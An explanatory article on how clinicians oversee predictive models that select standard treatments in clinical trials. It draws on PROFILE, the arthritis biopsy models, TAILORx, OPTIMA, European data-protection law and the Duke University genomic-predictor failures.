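# Human oversight of predictive models that select standard-of-care treatment in clinical trials

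## How does a model come to choose standard treatment in a trial?

In a clinical trial, researchers treat people according to a written plan and record how they fare. Some trials now include a predictive model, an algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate how that patient will fare on each of several treatments. When those treatments are established ones, the model makes a choice that the patient's doctor would otherwise make. Human oversight means that a clinician reviews the model's choice before the patient gets the treatment, and is able and permitted to choose something else.

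The standard of care (SoC) is a treatment that doctors already accept for the patient's condition, as opposed to the experimental treatment. Many conditions have more than one, and two such treatments are called SoC1 and SoC2. The sponsor, usually a company or a university, initiates and manages the trial. The trial's plan, called the protocol, sets out who may enter, what they receive and what counts as success. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the protocol to protect the participants. At each hospital, a clinician called the investigator is responsible for the trial and its participants.

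In a randomised trial, software assigns patients to treatments at random. The groups therefore differ only by luck, and researchers can attribute a large difference in outcome to the treatment. A model that selects treatments instead assigns patients according to their measured features, so the patients given SoC1 differ in those features from the patients given SoC2. Whether this helps anyone depends on what a doctor can learn from those features.

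### Prognostic and predictive biomarkers

A biomarker is a biological measurement, such as the activity of a gene or the level of a protein in the blood. A prognostic biomarker indicates how a patient is likely to fare under either treatment. A predictive biomarker indicates which treatment will work better for that patient. If p1 is a patient's chance of a good outcome on SoC1 and p2 is the chance on SoC2, a prognostic marker shifts p1 and p2 in the same direction, while a predictive marker changes the gap between them, p1 − p2. The choice between treatments depends on this gap.

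People confuse prognostic and predictive markers because a prognostic marker can look predictive in a study without a suitable comparison. Patients with a favourable marker who do well on a drug might have done well on any treatment. Proving that a marker is predictive therefore requires a randomised comparison with the marker measured in both groups, as the review *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* explains, and a formal test of interaction, which checks whether the treatment's effect differs with the marker. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* cautions against the common shortcut of inferring an interaction from a significant effect in one subgroup and a non-significant effect in another. The analyst has to compare the two effects directly.

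A prognostic marker can still help guide treatment. If a drug halves everyone's risk, it lowers a 40% risk by 20 percentage points but a 4% risk by only two, so a patient at 4% may reasonably decline the drug because of its side effects. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* lists "risk magnification" as one name for this pattern.

The PROFILE trial in Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, used a 17-gene blood test to sort patients into two roughly equal groups: IBDhi, with a higher risk of needing stronger treatment later, and IBDlo, with a lower risk. In the trial's protocol, *PRedicting Outcomes For Crohn’s dIsease using a moLecular biomarkEr (PROFILE)*, Parkes, Noor and colleagues (2018) hypothesised that IBDhi patients would gain more from a "top-down" strategy, which gives the antibody infliximab plus an immune-suppressing drug from the start. They expected that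 IBDlo patients could manage on "accelerated step-up", in which doctors add those drugs only as the disease flares. Software randomised patients within each biomarker group to one of the two strategies, so the test did not determine anyone's treatment. Neither patients nor clinicians knew the biomarker result. Local investigators still made some decisions, such as which of three immune-suppressing drugs to prescribe.

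The planning figures show roughly how a useful biomarker would have performed. The team expected remission in 30% of IBDhi patients on step-up and 70% on top-down, a gain of 40 percentage points. For IBDlo patients they expected 80% and 90%, a gain of 10 points. The expected interaction was the difference between those gains, 30 points. Noor, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A biomarker-stratified comparison of top-down versus accelerated step-up treatment strategies*, reported an interaction of 1 point among the 386 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from −15 to 15. Overall, 79% of patients on top-down stayed in remission without steroids or surgery to week 48, against 15% on step-up.

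So the biomarker could not help a doctor choose between the two strategies. The trial also failed to reproduce the link with prognosis seen in two earlier groups of patients. Noor and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, one being that doctors in the trial watched patients more closely and escalated treatment sooner than the doctors whose practice the test was based on. Three of the authors had co-founded the company behind the test, which makes their negative finding easier to trust. If hospitals had adopted the test on the earlier evidence and assigned IBDlo patients to step-up, about half of all patients would have received the strategy with the far lower remission rate.

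### From a tissue sample to a prescription

PROFILE's test labelled a patient's risk. A model that chooses treatment has to do more, and a project in rheumatoid arthritis shows all the steps. In *Deep molecular profiling of synovial biopsies in the STRAP trial*, Lewis, Çubuk and colleagues (2025) used data from a trial that had randomised patients to etanercept, tocilizumab or rituximab, three established drugs that each target a different part of the immune system.

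Before treatment begins, a doctor takes tissue from the lining of an inflamed joint. A laboratory measures the activity of 524 genes in the tissue, and software rescales the readings to match the data used to train the prediction models. There are three models, one per drug, and each combines 17 to 26 of the genes with two or three clinical facts about the patient. Each model estimates the probability that the patient will reach low disease activity after 16 weeks.

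The algorithm then picks the drug class with the highest probability. If all three probabilities are below the 50% threshold, it labels the patient "biomarker negative", and the doctor can turn to a different class of drug. Finally, a clinician signs the prescription. Before that, only the biopsy and a couple of clinical entries require anyone's judgement about this particular patient.

The people who built the model had to make many judgements, including what counts as a response. Lewis and colleagues compared several definitions and chose a score that combines an examination of 28 joints with a blood marker of inflammation, partly because doctors use it routinely and partly because two of their three models predicted it best. They could not build reliable models for an alternative index that leaves out blood markers. Including a blood marker matters because drugs of tocilizumab's type directly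 lower some inflammation markers, which can make their response rates look higher. Lewis and colleagues answer that each model only compares patients on the same drug. This is a fair answer for each model alone, but a weaker one for the final step, where the algorithm compares tocilizumab's probability with the other two and picks the largest.

The models predict response fairly well, but far from perfectly. Each learned from around 70 patients. On patients held back from training, the area under the curve was about 0.75 for each drug. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tocilizumab and rituximab models performed similarly in a separate trial, at 0.71 and 0.79, but no comparable trial existed for etanercept. Lewis and colleagues report higher figures for the final gene panel, 0.82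 to 0.87, but these probably overstate its accuracy because they come from leftover tissue of patients in the same trial that supplied the training data. Accurately predicting response to one drug also doesn't show whether the patient would have done worse on another. Lewis and colleagues write that the algorithm needs its own randomised trial.

### Models under test and models in the background

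That trial is now recruiting. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Are RNA signatures (biomarkers) in the tissue which surrounds the joints* (2023), last updated in September 2026, half the patients are randomly assigned to etanercept or sarilumab, a drug with the same target as tocilizumab. For the other half, a laboratory analyses the biopsy within two weeks, and patients with a drug-target biomarker get the matching drug. Patients without one are randomly assigned to one of the two drugs. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* calls this layout a biomarker-strategy design, which randomises patients between treatment chosen with the biomarker and treatment chosen without it. Doctors already use both drugs, so the trial tests the method of choosing between them.

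A model can also choose standard treatment in a trial that is testing something else. Suppose a company tests a new drug on top of standard treatment, which may be either SoC1 or SoC2. The protocol can leave the choice between them to the investigator or give it to a model. Only the new drug is randomised. If the model chooses the background treatment, it does so for patients in both arms, so comparing the arms does not show whether it chose well. If it regularly picks the worse treatment, patients in both arms are affected alike, and the main result for the new drug can still look sound. Unless the sponsor plans a separate check, only the investigators are in a position to notice.

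The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), which authorises drug trials in Italy, was dealing with such questions by 2021. *Guide to the submission of a request for authorisation* (Dri, Agricola and colleagues, 2021), the agency's advice to sponsors, includes two scenarios modelled on applications its trials office had received. In Case Study 1, AI is used only before the trial, to identify a promising molecule. The agency does not expect details of that model, since no participant's safety or treatment depends on it.

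In Case Study 2, developers analyse past data from a specific population and build a model to identify prognostic biomarkers and molecular predictors of response to therapy. In the prospective part of the project, the model analyses each new participant's profile to distinguish good responders from poor ones, and the profile directs the choice of therapy. The primary objective is to assess the model's efficacy, so the model is under test here too. Dri and colleagues note that a model that is not under study but still selects a participant's treatment would count as clinical decision support software, which makes medical device rules relevant.

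The scenario leaves unclear whether the investigator must follow the model's choice, which is the point that matters most for oversight. Allocation to the best treatment "is performed following the indication of each subject's profile", which sounds like an order, but the next sentence describes the AI's role as to "guide the Investigator to choose the best therapy", which sounds like advice. The scenario includes no rule for an investigator who disagrees. It also combines prognostic biomarkers and predictors of response in one model without separating their roles, and PROFILE shows what can go wrong when developers expect a prognostic marker to guide treatment.

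### Thirty-three potential problems

A year later, three members of the group behind that guide published a more systematic study of what could go wrong. In *Regulatory Considerations on the use of Machine Learning based tools*, Massella, Dri and Gramaglia (2022) asked five assessors at a national regulator's trials office, all of whom had assessed trials involving AI, to list the problems such a trial might raise. The assessors listed 33 potential issues and tagged each with one or more of seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a set of European ethics guidelines. The most common tag was technical robustness and safety, which they applied to 18 issues. They tagged seven issues with "human agency and oversight", the requirement that people keep their autonomy and their own decision-making.

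Two of the seven bear directly on the choice of treatment. One is a lack of human oversight that ends in the prescription of a suboptimal SoC. The other is a predictive model that takes decisions autonomously, without the investigator. Biomarkers may point to one SoC, the assessors reasoned, when the investigator would choose a different one after considering "other patient conditions and information". The other five mostly concern what a reviewer would need in order to judge the output at all:

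- a description of how the algorithm generates its output
- access for the regulator to the development data and the algorithm
- a risk assessment of the tool as decision support
- biomarker data gathered under controlled conditions
- some way for the investigator to react to missing data

Autonomous decisions are a concern even when the model works well, because a model can be accurate about everything it measures and still lack the one fact that would change a doctor's mind. The assessors also tagged this issue with fairness and accountability, presumably because patients with unusual conditions would be the ones harmed and because it is unclear who answers for a prescription that no clinician really chose. Massella and colleagues conclude that investigators should always be able to reject the model's output.

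If a sample fails or a laboratory result arrives late, some software estimates the missing value and returns a score that looks like any other. An investigator who sees only the name of the selected treatment cannot tell that the selection was based partly on an estimate.

Two further issues on the list are not tagged as oversight issues, though they probably should be. The first is a patient whom the model rates a good responder to both SoC1 and SoC2. The assessors treated this as a source of statistical bias, but it is also where the investigator's other knowledge should count most, since the model's prediction gives little reason to prefer either treatment. A rule that simply takes the higher score, as the arthritis algorithm does, names one treatment without showing that the scores were nearly tied. The second issue is that no benchmark is stated for a "good responder". Without one, nobody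 outside the development team knows whether the phrase means a 51% chance or a 90% chance, and an investigator cannot tell a narrow call from a clear one.

Massella and colleagues acknowledge most of the exercise's limits and do not claim that the list is complete. One team at one office produced it from its own experience. They treat each assessor's tagging as expert judgement that is "unquestionable" for the purpose of the exercise, and they report no detailed data from any specific trial. The paper is not independent support for AIFA's guide, because it took the guide as its starting point. Seven out of 33 is a count of distinct concerns, and the paper has no figures on how often a model has displaced an investigator's judgement or harmed anyone by doing so.

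### A hypothetical patient

A hypothetical case illustrates the assessors' worry. A woman with breast cancer joins a trial in which she will receive either a new drug or a placebo on top of chemotherapy. Two chemotherapy regimens, SoC1 and SoC2, are standard for her cancer. Only SoC1 contains an anthracycline, a type of drug that is effective against breast cancer but can damage the heart muscle. The trial's model uses the activity of genes in her tumour to estimate her chance of a good response at 72% on SoC1 and 64% on SoC2. Both estimates are above its 60% threshold, and it selects SoC1. But a scan in her hospital record shows that her heart already pumps less strongly than it should. The model doesn't receive this information because it has no field for it.

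Nothing in the chain has malfunctioned. The sample was good, the measurement was correct, and the forecast about the tumour may well be right. If the tumour shrinks, a study of the model's accuracy will count her as a success, whatever happens to her heart. A data manager would find no missing data, because every field the model uses is filled in.

The sponsor could exclude such patients, as the rheumatoid arthritis trial excludes people with severe heart failure. But an entry rule needs a cutoff, and a woman with milder impairment may still qualify. The investigator is then the only person in the process who can consider her tumour score and heart scan together. Whether she gets the anthracycline depends on whether the investigator does so and on what the protocol then allows the investigator to do.

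## When does a recommendation become a decision?

Suppose the investigator does read the heart scan and prefers SoC2, the regimen without the anthracycline. Whether the patient gets it depends on how much authority the protocol gives the model. That authority has roughly five levels, shown here for the same patient.

| Level | What the investigator can do | What happens if the investigator does nothing |
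|---|---|---|
| Information only | Read the two estimates, 72% and 64%, and prescribe either regimen | The patient has no prescription |
| Recommendation | Read "SoC1" and prescribe either regimen | The patient has no prescription |
| Default | Change an order for SoC1 that the software has already placed | The patient gets SoC1 |
| Assignment with permitted exceptions | Depart from SoC1 only for a reason that the protocol accepts | The patient gets SoC1 |
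| Binding assignment | Give SoC1 or take the patient off the trial's treatment | The patient gets SoC1 |

At the default level and above, the patient gets the model's choice even if nobody has looked at it. The step from recommendation to default is therefore the most important one on the scale, but the protocol may not show it. A sponsor can describe the tool as "decision support" and still have the software place the order in advance, which only someone who has seen the prescribing screen will know. Massella and colleagues consider the level of autonomy crucial to a regulator's assessment because the risks and the liability for a medical error both change with it. Patients can refuse treatment at every level, so "binding" describes only the investigator's position.

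### TAILORx: one score, two kinds of authority

Two large breast cancer trials illustrate this. After surgery for a hormone-sensitive tumour, patients usually take endocrine therapy, which blocks or lowers oestrogen, for at least five years. It is harder to decide whether they should have chemotherapy first. Both options are standard, and commercial tests now help doctors choose by converting gene activity in the tumour into a score.

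The American trial TAILORx enrolled 10,273 patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. It used a 21-gene test called Oncotype DX, which gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. *The clinician’s perspective on the 21-gene assay in early breast cancer* gives the three bands:

- 0 to 10: 1,619 patients, all assigned to endocrine therapy alone
- 11 to 25: 6,711 patients, randomised between endocrine therapy alone (3,399) and endocrine therapy plus chemotherapy (3,312)
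- 26 to 100: 1,389 patients, all assigned to both

So the score chose the treatment for 31% of these patients. For the rest it only determined that chance would choose.

The trial could compare treatments only in the middle band, where the two groups did about equally well. *Personalised medicine and the decision to withhold chemotherapy in early breast cancer* reports nine-year survival of 93.9% and 93.8%, but notes a large loss to follow-up. The lowest band had no comparison group because nobody in it was meant to have chemotherapy. However, *Clinical outcomes in patients with node-negative breast cancer* reports that 99.3% of those patients had no distant recurrence within five years, so chemotherapy could have prevented distant recurrence in at most 0.7% of them over that period. The same argument can't be made for the highest band.

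Originally, a test score below 18 counted as low, 18 to 30 as intermediate and 31 or more as high. The trial's designers lowered both boundaries to reduce the risk of undertreating patients. This moved a woman with a score of 28 from the intermediate group, where the right treatment was uncertain, to a group that the protocol assigned to chemotherapy. The designers had therefore made most of the decision about her treatment years before her diagnosis.

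Joseph Sparano, who led TAILORx, and his colleagues reported in 2018 that 185 patients randomised to endocrine therapy alone had chemotherapy anyway (5.4%), while 608 of those randomised to chemotherapy did not have it (18.4%). These patients had been assigned treatment at random rather than by the score, so resistance to the score is better measured in the highest band, where the score did determine the assignment. Sparano and colleagues reported in 2020 that 89 of the 1,389 patients in that band (6%) had no chemotherapy. This figure combines cases where doctors overruled the score with cases where patients declined the drugs.

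### Why a low override rate proves nothing

In ordinary practice the same score is only advice. *The impact of Oncotype DX breast cancer assay results on clinical practice* covers more than 700 British patients whose doctors were free to ignore the score. Of those with a score above 30, 93.0% had chemotherapy, compared with 2.6% of those with a score below 18. The British cutoff for a high score was higher than TAILORx's, so the doctors had a stronger reason to follow a high score. Still, 93% is so close to the 94% in TAILORx's highest band, where the protocol prescribed chemotherapy, that someone who saw only the treatment records could not tell which doctors had a choice.

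There are two explanations for such high agreement. The doctors may have considered each case and found that the score was right, or they may have stopped considering. The override rate can't distinguish between them, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Let d be the share of discordant cases, in which the investigator's independent choice would differ from the model's. Let r be the share of those cases in which the investigator insists. If nobody overrides a choice they agree with, then:

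override rate = d × r

If an investigator overrides the model for 2% of patients, she may have disagreed with it about only two patients in every hundred and overridden it both times. She may also have disagreed about 40 and accepted the model's choice for 38 of them. A trial monitor would see two overrides in either case. The override rate also doesn't show whether the investigator or the model was right, because that depends on how the patients fared.

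A trial can learn more about a score's influence by recording the doctor's choice before the score arrives. The EMIT-1 study did this with Prosigna, a 50-gene test. *Impact of Prosigna test on adjuvant treatment decision* reports that the treatment plan changed for 28% of the 2,178 patients with a usable result after their doctors saw it. Among patients whose doctors had first planned chemotherapy, 45% ended up with endocrine therapy alone. Comparing the plans before and after measures the score's influence directly, but may overstate it somewhat, because a doctor who knows that a test result is coming has less reason to think hard about a provisional plan.

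The reasons for overrides also help show whether anyone is reviewing the patients. In *Long-term prospective outcome data using EndoPredict as risk stratification*, a hospital's tumour board, the group of specialists who discuss each case, had another genomic score as advice. The board recommended chemotherapy for six of 238 low-risk patients (2.5%) and advised against it for 13 of 130 high-risk patients (10%). These rates are low too, but the board gave reasons such as young age, a tumour in the other breast or other illnesses, so it was clearly considering individual patients. Of the 117 high-risk patients who were advised to have chemotherapy, 30 did not have it. A trial that recorded only the treatment received would count these 30 as departures from the score along with the board's 13, even though the 30 had nothing to do with a doctor's review.

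### Five conditions for a real review

To review a model's choice properly, an investigator needs to see what the output is based on and have relevant information that the model lacks. The investigator also needs the authority to change the treatment, enough time, and the competence to judge the output. The review can fail if any one of these five is missing.

If the screen shows only "SoC1", the investigator, who knows about the heart scan, can't tell whether the model's estimates for the two regimens are 72% and 71% or 72% and 40%. She would switch to SoC2 without much hesitation in the first case, but might accept some risk to the heart in the second. Clinicians in ADAPT-Sepsis, a trial of how long to give antibiotics, also received advice without the biomarker values behind it.

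A sponsor might instead employ an expert at head office who sees both estimates and every gene reading and can change the treatment. If the expert has only the data file that the model used, they can catch a faulty calculation but will not know about the heart scan.

A site doctor may find the scan and understand exactly what it means but lack the authority to act on it, because the protocol has no exception for mild heart impairment and the sponsor's medical monitor refuses to make one. The doctor may also lack time, for example if the result arrives on Friday evening, chemotherapy starts on Monday morning, and the scan is at another hospital whose records office is closed for the weekend.

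Competence is harder to check. An investigator who reads "72%" as the chance of a cure, when it is the chance that the tumour responds, will give SoC1 too much weight. Massella and colleagues warn that software built on data from a highly specialised hospital may be harder to manage at less experienced ones. In the British series, hospitals had ordered between five and 136 tests each, and a doctor at the hospital with five had little opportunity to learn what a borderline score means.

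These five conditions make a review possible, but an investigator can still accept the recommendation without reviewing it, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many people would.

### OPTIMA: who was told the score

The OPTIMA trial deliberately did not meet the first of these conditions. It recruited people aged 40 or over with hormone-sensitive breast cancer who would ordinarily have chemotherapy, most of them because the cancer had reached their lymph nodes. Half were randomised to chemotherapy followed by endocrine therapy. For the other half, the Prosigna score determined treatment. A score above 60 meant chemotherapy, and a score of 60 or below meant endocrine therapy alone. Because the control group had chemotherapy whatever a doctor might have preferred, OPTIMA compares using the score with a fixed policy, and can't show whether using the score leads to better treatment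 choices than a doctor would make.

Under University College London's *OPTIMA Protocol* (2023), the hospital sent a piece of the tumour to a central laboratory, which reported the score to the trial office. The trial office then emailed the hospital to say whether the patient was to have chemotherapy. A patient could be assigned chemotherapy because she was in the control group, because she had a high score, or because the test had failed, and the hospital wasn't told which. The trial office delayed the emails for control patients by about the time a test would take, so that nobody could guess the reason from the date.

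If the answer was no chemotherapy, the hospital could work out that the score was 60 or below, but not whether it was 12 or 59. The feasibility study used Oncotype DX but withheld the score in the same way. In the study's report, *OPTIMA prelim*, Stein, Dunn and Bartlett (2016) explain that withholding the score was meant to prevent bias in how clinicians behaved and to lower the risk that people would reject the assigned treatment.

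Hiding the scores made sense for a trial, because if doctors had known which patients scored 58 and given them chemotherapy to be safe, OPTIMA would no longer have tested a cutoff of 60. But it also prevented doctors from taking into account how close a score was to the cutoff, which was itself uncertain. The cutoff was the existing boundary between intermediate and high risk for patients without lymph node involvement, but most OPTIMA patients had lymph node involvement. The protocol describes choosing a threshold for chemotherapy without randomised evidence as "at best intelligent guesswork".

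On the scale of authority, OPTIMA is an assignment with permitted exceptions. If the laboratory found that a tumour was a different type from the one first diagnosed, the hospital had to treat it as that type. Investigators could also take a patient off the trial's treatment at their discretion. The protocol lists no criteria for doing so, and the trial kept following these patients. Doctors chose the chemotherapy drugs from a list of standard regimens and had to name their choice before randomisation.

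Doctors had the most influence before a patient had a score. A patient could enter the trial only if her doctor considered chemotherapy appropriate and judged her fit for it. This requirement would have caught a serious heart problem, but it also let doctors who distrusted the test avoid it. Stein and colleagues found that some were reluctant to enter patients with many affected lymph nodes or a high-grade tumour, because those patients might then go without chemotherapy. Only 18% of the tumours in the feasibility study had a high score, when the team had expected 30%, and Stein and colleagues suggest that doctors' selection of patients may partly explain the difference. A count of overrides would miss this selection, because a patient who never enters the trial has no assignment to override.

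The first results came out in May 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026), 91.8% of the control group and 90.3% of the test-directed group were alive and free of invasive breast cancer after five years. The difference was within the team's preset margin of three percentage points. Among patients with low scores, about two-thirds of the total, the figures were 94.8% and 93.6%. Median follow-up was only four years, which is short for a cancer that often returns late, but Robert Stein, who leads the trial, says most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears within five years. He also disclosed a financial relationship with Veracyte, the company that sells Prosigna.

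These results support the score as a general policy, but less firmly for the patients whom doctors were most reluctant to enroll. For low-score patients with four to nine affected nodes, the hazard ratio was 1.19 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 2.29). This is compatible with a rate of recurrence or death that is substantially lower without chemotherapy, or more than twice as high.

The published results do not include a count of overrides. *OPTIMA trial* (2024), a patient information page updated this year, lists 2,215 people randomised to the control group and 2,214 to the test-directed group. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that the main analysis included 2,059 and 2,094 of them, so it left out 156 people (7.0%) from the control group and 120 (5.4%) from the test-directed group. These exclusions are not a count of refusals, because the protocol also excludes people later found to have been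 ineligible.

### When the score itself is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recommendation seems to fall outside this rule because a doctor makes the final choice.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned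 about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency wouldn't have to explain the score if it hadn't decided anything.

A trial can look quite similar. The sponsor's laboratory produces a score about a person's health, and the hospital acts on it without being able to explain it. Whether someone has chemotherapy surely counts as a significant effect. The question matters in practice for OPTIMA, which recruited in Sweden and Norway as well as Britain, according to University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026). Both Sweden and Norway apply the EU regulation.

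There are also good arguments against the comparison. The Court was ruling on credit scores and phrased its answer in terms of contracts. Doctors have professional duties to their patients that lenders don't have to borrowers, and in OPTIMA a doctor had examined each patient and judged her suitable for the trial. But that judgement came before the score, and nobody had to repeat it afterwards.

If an assignment is binding, a sponsor would struggle to argue that the hospital decides anything, even without the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment matters more for defaults and recommendations, where a doctor is formally in charge. But its phrase "draws strongly" could describe both investigators in the earlier calculation, the one who agrees with the model after checking and the one who gives in. Guidance from Europe's data protection regulators helps to separate them by requiring a reviewer who has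 the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These requirements closely match three of the five conditions above.

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, but the person keeps the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Decisions based on health or genetic data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Agreeing to join a trial does not automatically provide this consent. The European Data Protection Board advised in 2019 that consent to take part in a trial is distinct from consent as the legal basis for using personal data, and many sponsors rely on a different legal basis. A sponsor that wants a model to decide alone would therefore have to ask participants for that consent specifically, and would still need a person who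 can intervene.

The wording of the law is also changing. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It keeps stricter limits for health and genetic data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of the EU's Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are lawful, which would still include explicit consent. The existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

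## What happened when faulty predictors chose chemotherapy at Duke University?

Between 2007 and 2010, three cancer trials at Duke University used gene-activity tests to choose patients' chemotherapy. Outside statisticians could not reproduce the tests' published results, and eventually neither could Duke. The fullest account is the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), written by an expert committee that questioned Duke's leaders about the case.

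### From cell lines to patients

The tests came from Anil Potti, a cancer doctor, and his mentor Joseph Nevins. In 2006 they and their colleagues published a method that made personalised chemotherapy look fairly simple. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) keeps a panel of about 60 tumour cell lines and publishes how strongly each drug slows their growth. For each drug, the team picked the cell lines it affected most (sensitive) and least (resistant). They then found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups and trained a model on those genes. If a patient's tumour resembled the sensitive cells, the model predicted that the drug would work.

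Three trials then used such tests to choose treatment:

| Trial | Sensitivity tests used | Choice of treatment | Patients enrolled by July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer, from 2007 | Cisplatin | Cisplatin and gemcitabine, or pemetrexed and gemcitabine | 47 of 80 planned |
| Early lung cancer after surgery, from 2007 | Vinorelbine and pemetrexed | Cisplatin and vinorelbine, or cisplatin and pemetrexed | 24 of 117 planned |
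| Early breast cancer before surgery, from 2008 | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | Chemotherapy with doxorubicin or with docetaxel | 56 of 270 planned |

According to the advanced lung cancer trial's registry entry, *Study Using a Genomic Predictor of Platinum Resistance to Guide Therapy*, patients with a "cisplatin-sensitive" tumour got cisplatin and gemcitabine, and patients with a "cisplatin-resistant" tumour got pemetrexed and gemcitabine. The entry includes no exceptions, so the assignment looks binding. In the version from early 2009, the principal investigator was Potti, who had also helped to develop the test.

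Both regimens were accepted treatments, but the standard was a pair of drugs that included a platinum drug such as cisplatin. Guidelines listed pairs without platinum as an alternative. According to the registry entry, only 30% of patients had platinum-sensitive disease, so the team presumably expected the test to select the alternative for most patients.

Duke counted 127 patients enrolled in the three trials as of 23 July 2010, the day it suspended them for the last time. Later registry figures are higher for the two lung trials. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Using a Genomic Predictor of Platinum Resistance to Guide Therapy* has 101 patients rather than 47, and AI Analytics' *Adjuvant Cisplatin With Either Genomic-Guided Vinorelbine or Pemetrexed* has 31 rather than 24. The trials never reopened, so later enrolment can't explain the difference. The registry may include people who agreed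 to take part but never received an assignment, but this is a guess.

### What Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes were statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Their colleagues wanted to use the Duke tests and asked them to check how the method worked. The published descriptions weren't detailed enough to repeat the analysis, and months of correspondence with the Duke team did not resolve this. So they worked backwards, trying different combinations of cell lines and genes until the Duke team's software reproduced the published figures. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes several kinds of error.

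One error was in the gene list for the cisplatin test, where 41 of the 45 entries were off by one row. For those entries, the Duke paper listed the neighbours of the genes that the software had picked. The software had not picked the other four genes. These were the DNA-repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a biological reason to believe in the test, and the chip used to measure gene activity did not measure two of them.

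Another error was a reversal of the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels. In the doxorubicin data, the cells labeled sensitive included the line NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. The pemetrexed labels were also reversed. For every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one place, the labels had been reversed at least once.

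Only 84 of the 122 patient samples used to validate the doxorubicin test were distinct, and some were labelled sensitive in one column and resistant in another. After a journal correction, the Duke team posted a new list of 95 samples. Only 80 of these were distinct, and six of them still had both labels. The leukaemia study that had supplied the samples classed 48 of the 80 as sensitive, while the Duke list classed 61 as resistant.

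When Baggerly and Coombes tried the method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance. They concluded that the approach didn't work.

The Duke team replied that nearly all the mistakes were clerical errors in the posted files and had not affected the tests. Baggerly and Coombes could not rule this out, because they had reconstructed published analyses, not the software that assigned patients. But the reply meant that nobody outside Duke could tell which version of the labels the trials were using.

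### How a reversed label picks the worse drug

A model of this kind learns to tell two groups of cells apart. Only the labels, which are sometimes just a 0 or a 1 in a spreadsheet, show which group the drug harmed. If someone swaps the labels, the model separates the groups just as well but predicts "resistant" for sensitive cells and "sensitive" for resistant ones, so a test that would have been right about 80% of patients is wrong about 80% of them.

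In the trial for early lung cancer, a patient might have had a 70% chance of responding to pemetrexed and a 50% chance of responding to vinorelbine. If only the pemetrexed labels were reversed, an otherwise accurate model would predict a 30% chance of response to pemetrexed, and the patient would get vinorelbine, the worse drug. A second patient, with the same chance on vinorelbine but a 30% chance on pemetrexed, would be given a 70% chance on pemetrexed and receive it, although it was the worse drug for them. With the labels reversed, a more accurate signature would misdirect patients more reliably.

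If the signature has no predictive value, the test chooses drugs no better than chance, and swapping its labels makes no difference on average. Baggerly and Coombes thought this was the more likely case, but warned that if the method did work, a reversed pemetrexed test could put patients at risk. Their warning concerned the advanced lung cancer trial, but according to the Institute of Medicine, that trial used only the cisplatin test, and the early lung cancer trial used the pemetrexed test to choose drugs.

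Validation should catch a reversal, because the predictions will disagree with patients' actual outcomes. But if the labels in the validation data are also reversed, the wrong predictions will match them and the predictor will look accurate.

### Suspension, restart and closure

Journals published two of the statisticians' letters about the Duke work and rejected three. Duke's leaders thought the dispute was a disagreement about obscure methods until September 2009, when Baggerly and Coombes published their full reconstruction in a statistics journal. Around the same time, the NCI was reviewing a proposal for another lung cancer trial that would have used six of the tests. Its reviewers found serious discrepancies in the proposal and noticed that Duke was already treating patients based on similar tests.

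The NCI contacted Duke, which stopped enrolling patients in October. Duke told the patients already in the trials about the controversy and asked for their consent again. Its ethics committee then commissioned two outside statisticians to find out whether the Duke team had dealt with the criticisms and whether the methods were valid.

During the review, the Duke team posted new data on the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests. Baggerly examined the data, found that all the validation samples were mislabelled, and sent Duke a report. Nevins asked the university to withhold the report from the two reviewers, and its leaders agreed because they feared it would bias the review. The reviewers also wrongly believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed test. They judged the tests "viable and likely to succeed", even though they could not find enough detail about the methods to replicate the papers.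 Duke restarted all three trials in early 2010.

That spring the NCI discovered that it was partly funding the advanced lung trial and demanded the data and code for the cisplatin test. Lisa McShane, an NCI statistician, could not reproduce the published results. In July, The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that Potti had misstated his credentials, and more than 30 statisticians wrote to the NCI's director about the trials. Duke suspended the trials again within days.

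In the decisive check, William Barry, a statistician at Duke, compared the drug-sensitivity figures that the NCI had received with the laboratory's source data and found that they differed. The test predicted the incorrect figures well but did not predict the correct ones at all. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010, and the third was listed as terminated by February 2011.

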